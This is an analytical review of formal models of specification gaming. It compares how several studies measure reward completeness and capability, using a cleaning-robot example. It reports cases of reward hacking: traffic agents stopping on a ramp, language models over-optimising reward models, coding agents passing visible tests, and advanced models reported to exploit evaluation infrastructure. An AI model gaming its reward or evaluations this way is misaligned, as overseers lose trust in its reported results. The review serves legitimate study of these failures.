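Minimax regret comes closest to having all five properties. A correct statement about R* removes candidate reward functions from the set instead of adding a term for the robot to maximise, so the guaranteed limit on regret cannot get worse, although the actual regret can. But minimax regret assumes a system that plans for every candidate reward function, so it can't be used to score a reward model that a training algorithm maximises as written, which is how the language models in these studies learned.

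## Why do formal models of specification gaming share no measure of completeness?

Formal models of specification gaming measure completeness differently mainly because they were built to answer different questions. The harm from a flaw in a specification depends on the environment and on how the system optimises, and each model holds different aspects of these fixed. None of the models predicts how often gaming occurs.

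Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count features, Wang and Huang count uncovered dimensions of quality, and Marklund and colleagues count bits. Three other models use quantities closer to what happens during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle between two rewards. *Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation between them on familiar behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early study of language models, varies the size of a reward model and the amount of its training data.

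| Model | Completeness | Capability | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Features named | None, since the robot optimises to the limit | Final utility |
| Wang and Huang | Share of dimensions not covered | Number of tools | Misdirected effort and lost quality |
| Marklund and colleagues | Bits about R* | Knowledge of the environment, or optimisation pressure | Whether expected true reward reaches a safety threshold |
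| Karwowski and colleagues | Angle between R_s and R* | Optimisation pressure | Whether more optimisation could lower true reward |
| *Correlated Proxies* | Correlation on a base policy's behaviour | Distance from the base policy | The smallest possible gain over the base policy |
| Gao and colleagues | Size and data of the reward model | Distance from the initial language model | True reward at each distance |

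### The angle between rewards

The angle that Karwowski and colleagues measure is a STARC distance, so it ignores differences that don't affect how rewards rank policies. Optimisation pressure ranges from a policy that acts at random to one that is optimal under R_s. Karwowski and colleagues use the model to explain why true reward often rises and then falls as pressure increases.

Suppose a cleaning robot divides an hour between idling, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the hall. Its two possible owners, Ana and Ben, have different reward functions, each at an angle of 60° to the specified one.

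| How the robot spends the hour | R_s | Ana's R* | Ben's R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hall | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal time on each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third kitchen, two thirds hall | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The robot starts with equal time on each. Idling less and spending more time in the hall raises R_s fastest, and both owners gain from it. Once no idle time is left, the robot can raise R_s further only by moving time from the kitchen to the hall. Ana's value then falls from 1.33 back to 1, while Ben's rises to 2.

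In general, the visit frequencies of all available policies form a solid with flat faces. A steepest-ascent optimiser moves in the direction of R_s until it hits a face, then slides along that face. True reward can start to fall there only if the angle between R_s and R* is larger than the angle between R_s and the perpendicular to the face (30° in this example). The second angle shrinks with each new face, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

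This leads to a rule for when to stop. If a designer knows only that the angle between R_s and R* is at most θ, they should stop when

gain in R_s per unit of distance < sin θ × size of R_s

where distance is the change in visit frequencies and the size of R_s leaves out the parts that don't affect rankings. As the robot moves time from the kitchen to the hall, the gain per unit of distance is half the size of R_s. A designer who allows for 60°, whose sine is 0.87, therefore stops the robot when its idle time runs out. This is the best stopping point for Ana but costs Ben 0.67.

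Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. In a separate set of random environments, the angle explained only 8 percent of the variation in the size of the fall. The example of Ana and Ben shows how this can happen, since one ends up with a loss and the other with the best possible result even though they have the same angle and the same optimiser.

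### Correlation on familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* compares R_s and R* on a base policy's behaviour because designers usually choose a reward that tracks what they want there. Its main theorem turns the correlation r into a guarantee:

gain in R* ≥ (1/r) × (gain in R_s − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's, with heavy weight on behaviour that was rare under the base policy. The guarantee covers only policies whose every behaviour has some chance of occurring under the base policy.

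If the cleaning robot's base policy is to spend equal time on each activity, r is 0.5, the cosine of 60°, for both owners. If the robot then switches to the hall full-time, the theorem guarantees a minimum gain of exactly zero. Ana gains nothing, while Ben's gain is the largest possible.

The correlation changes with the base policy. If the robot normally idles 90 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, r rises to 0.78 for Ana. If it never idles and splits its time between the two rooms, r is −1, and R_s no longer meets the model's definition of a proxy for what she wants.

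Something similar seems to happen in a traffic simulator where R_s is average speed and R* depends on commute time. In *Correlated Proxies*, the two rewards are clearly correlated under a standard model of human driving. Pan and colleagues, who built this pair of rewards, found a negative correlation, but they compared whole runs of policies trained on speed, while *Correlated Proxies* compares single steps. With either method, a correlation depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the reward.

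The theorem suggests penalising a policy for departing from the base policy's pattern of visits. The next table gives median true reward over five training runs. (The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.)

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty | Trained on R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
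| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, optimising R_s without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimising it with a suitable penalty did better. However, the results with a penalty use the type and strength that worked best in each task, and a designer without R* could not choose the penalty this way. The theory does recommend a strength, but calculating it requires r.

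The blank cell is for the language-model task, where a large reward model served as R*. The researchers did not train on that model because they found that a system could hack it too, with enough optimisation.

### Curves fitted to reward models

Gao and colleagues likewise used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as R*. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised language models against them. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) True reward followed two simple curves:

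Best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), at a value of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

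Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Size and data go into making a specification, but they don't measure what it leaves out. The coefficients α and β are closer to a measure of completeness, but finding them requires optimising the reward and scoring the results with R*.

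Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different faults. If a reward model's only fault is well-behaved random noise, selecting high-scoring answers partly selects those whose noise happened to raise their scores, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. When true reward does fall, they attribute it mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and the language model writes ever longer ones. A single completeness score could not generally capture both faults. In their reinforcement learning runs, though, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, so β alone was enough to rank them.

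*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements in place of R*. These methods have no separate reward model, so reward model size cannot be a general measure of completeness.

In a recent preprint, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons M and the KL divergence K:

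gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the system can do no better than find the highest-reward relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent.

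Aouad and colleagues then varied M over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as R*. For a small reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak true reward and log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With two larger reward models and noiseless comparisons, the square root fitted significantly better than log M.

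### How often, or how much

These models predict how much value a system loses or gains, or whether it can lose any. The results on omitted features and uncovered dimensions show that some harm always occurs when their conditions hold. The limit on bits applies to an average over possible objectives. A designer can use the angle to check whether more optimisation would lose value under some R* within range, and the correlation gives a minimum gain.

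The available frequencies are measurements, such as the 19.3 percent of simulated cases, which used randomly drawn rewards. Another is Pan and colleagues' finding that true reward fell for five of the nine rewards they had made wrong on purpose. Both figures depend on how the researchers chose their cases, and neither estimates how often designers' ordinary mistakes lead to gaming.

A model could predict a frequency if it included a distribution of objectives and environments. If half of all owners were like Ana and half like Ben, optimising R_s would end in a fall half the time. But nobody has such a distribution for real designers.

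The models also differ in what they count as specification gaming. With Ana as the owner, true reward rises and then falls, so Karwowski and colleagues would count the case. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, no hacking has occurred, because she would have to end worse off than under the base policy, and she ends exactly as well off. Her regret is half of the full range.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

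Designers cannot measure completeness in practice because R* is unavailable to them. This does not explain why theorists disagree, since a theorist can write down any R* and compute whatever they like from it. The unavailability of R* may still influence which quantity theorists choose, because a designer can count comparisons without knowing R* and might be able to guess a correlation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgement, but their guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

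A fuller explanation is that completeness depends on the environment and the optimiser. Ana's value peaked at 1.33 when the robot followed the steepest path. If the robot instead chooses each activity with probability proportional to exp(β × R_s), where β now stands for optimisation pressure, her value peaks at only 1.15, with the same reward and the same three activities. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial model than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two. However, this dependence rules out only a single number for the specification by itself. Theorists could still agree on a measure for a specification in a given environment and describe the optimiser separately.

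The angle can place omissions, wrong weights and narrow scope on one scale if R* is known and the environment is fixed, because each of these flaws only changes the direction of the reward. Results from the nine rewards built by Pan and colleagues hint at differences between kinds of flaw. True reward fell for one of the four rewards with wrong weights, three of the four that captured the wrong concept and the only one with too narrow a scope. But Pan and colleagues did not match the flaws for severity, so the concept errors may have been larger. Computing the angle for all nine would help to show whether the kind of flaw or its size explains the difference.

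Another possible reason is that some results change abruptly at a threshold and others change gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case needs only one missing feature, whereas the limit that depends on the number of comparisons changes gradually. This difference often comes from the strength of optimisation, not the measure of completeness. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward for the hall rises from 0.9 to 1.1 while the kitchen stays at 1. A robot that optimises fully switches from the kitchen to the hall, and Ana's value drops from 2 to 1. A robot that chooses probabilistically, with β equal to 1, barely changes its behaviour, and her value drops only from 1.28 to 1.26.

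Some studies now vary completeness while holding the rest largely fixed, but each varies only its own kind of completeness. Karwowski and colleagues moved from one reward to another in small steps within the same environment. Aouad and colleagues kept R*, the language model and the test prompts fixed while changing the amount of data, although the larger datasets also covered more prompts. For written tasks, *LHAW* and *AM-BENCH* delete parts of an instruction and keep the original grader. No dataset covered here records feature coverage, angle, correlation and bits for the same specifications, so researchers can't yet check which of these measures best predicts the loss.

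### Does capability make gaming worse?

The evidence on capability seems to conflict. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each of their nine flawed rewards, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. In five cases true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. For example, small networks controlling a car on a motorway ramp learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Stopping raises average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway don't have to slow down, but the car on the ramp never arrives. *SpecBench*, by contrast, found that coding agents built on stronger language models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores.

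The agents in the traffic study learned what to do only from the flawed reward. Those in the coding study also had a written description that specified everything the hidden tests check, so greater ability could help them do what the author wanted.

The incentives differed too. An incorrect program can pass all the visible tests, but so does a correct one, so a coding agent loses no specified reward by doing the task properly. In the traffic task, stopping the car scores higher than merging, so an agent that optimises R_s well enough must fail the commuters.

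"Capability" also meant different things in different studies. *SpecBench* used scores on a test of general knowledge, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the range of behaviour that a network could learn. They also tried other measures, and the choice affected their results. For an Atari game reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower true reward, but longer training on what appears to be the same reward eventually did.

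The results don't contradict each other, and they fit the hypothesis that capability reduces losses when a specification merely permits failure and increases them when it rewards failure. One of the four harmless cases supports this: an Atari agent rewarded for surviving without shooting earned more points as its network grew, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. However, the hypothesis came after the results, and neither study was designed to test it. The compiler that looked up its answers in a table also shows that coding agents can still choose the bad option.

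Language-model studies show a third pattern. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with higher true reward and gained less, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model in both cases, and the gap between specified and true reward was nearly equal. This suggests greater initial skill does not by itself make a system exploit a reward more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

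A formal model therefore needs separate variables for a system's initial skill, the behaviour it can learn and how hard it optimises. Even these may not be enough for the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since reported advanced models exploiting the evaluation infrastructure instead of completing the task, according to the preprint survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

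### One measure or several

A common measure would let researchers test one model's predictions with another's data. An experiment that varies correlation cannot confirm or refute a theorem about the number of features. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and found that existing frameworks for this kind of failure remain poorly connected. Some connections may be easy to make. In a problem with one state and a base policy that chooses every action equally often, the correlation in *Correlated Proxies* equals the cosine of the angle that Karwowski and colleagues use. The angle is the best candidate for a common measure because it covers every kind of flaw and, as a STARC distance, gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

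However, each model's parameter suits a particular decision. A developer deciding how many comparisons to buy needs a formula in M. An engineer deciding how far a traffic controller may depart from human driving needs a correlation and a measure of distance. Converting either into an angle would require R*, and the angle explained little of the variation in the size of falls. Putting different quantities on one scale can also hide what they mean. Ulurmak and Kurban propose a shared framework but decline to pool results from studies whose methods measure different things.

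The case for separate parameters seems stronger for designers, because a common measure that they cannot compute would not help them. But researchers who build test environments already have R*, so in small environments they could report the angle alongside their own parameter with little extra work. They would also have to report the environment and the strength of optimisation, since Ana and Ben's robot can do well or badly at the same angle.
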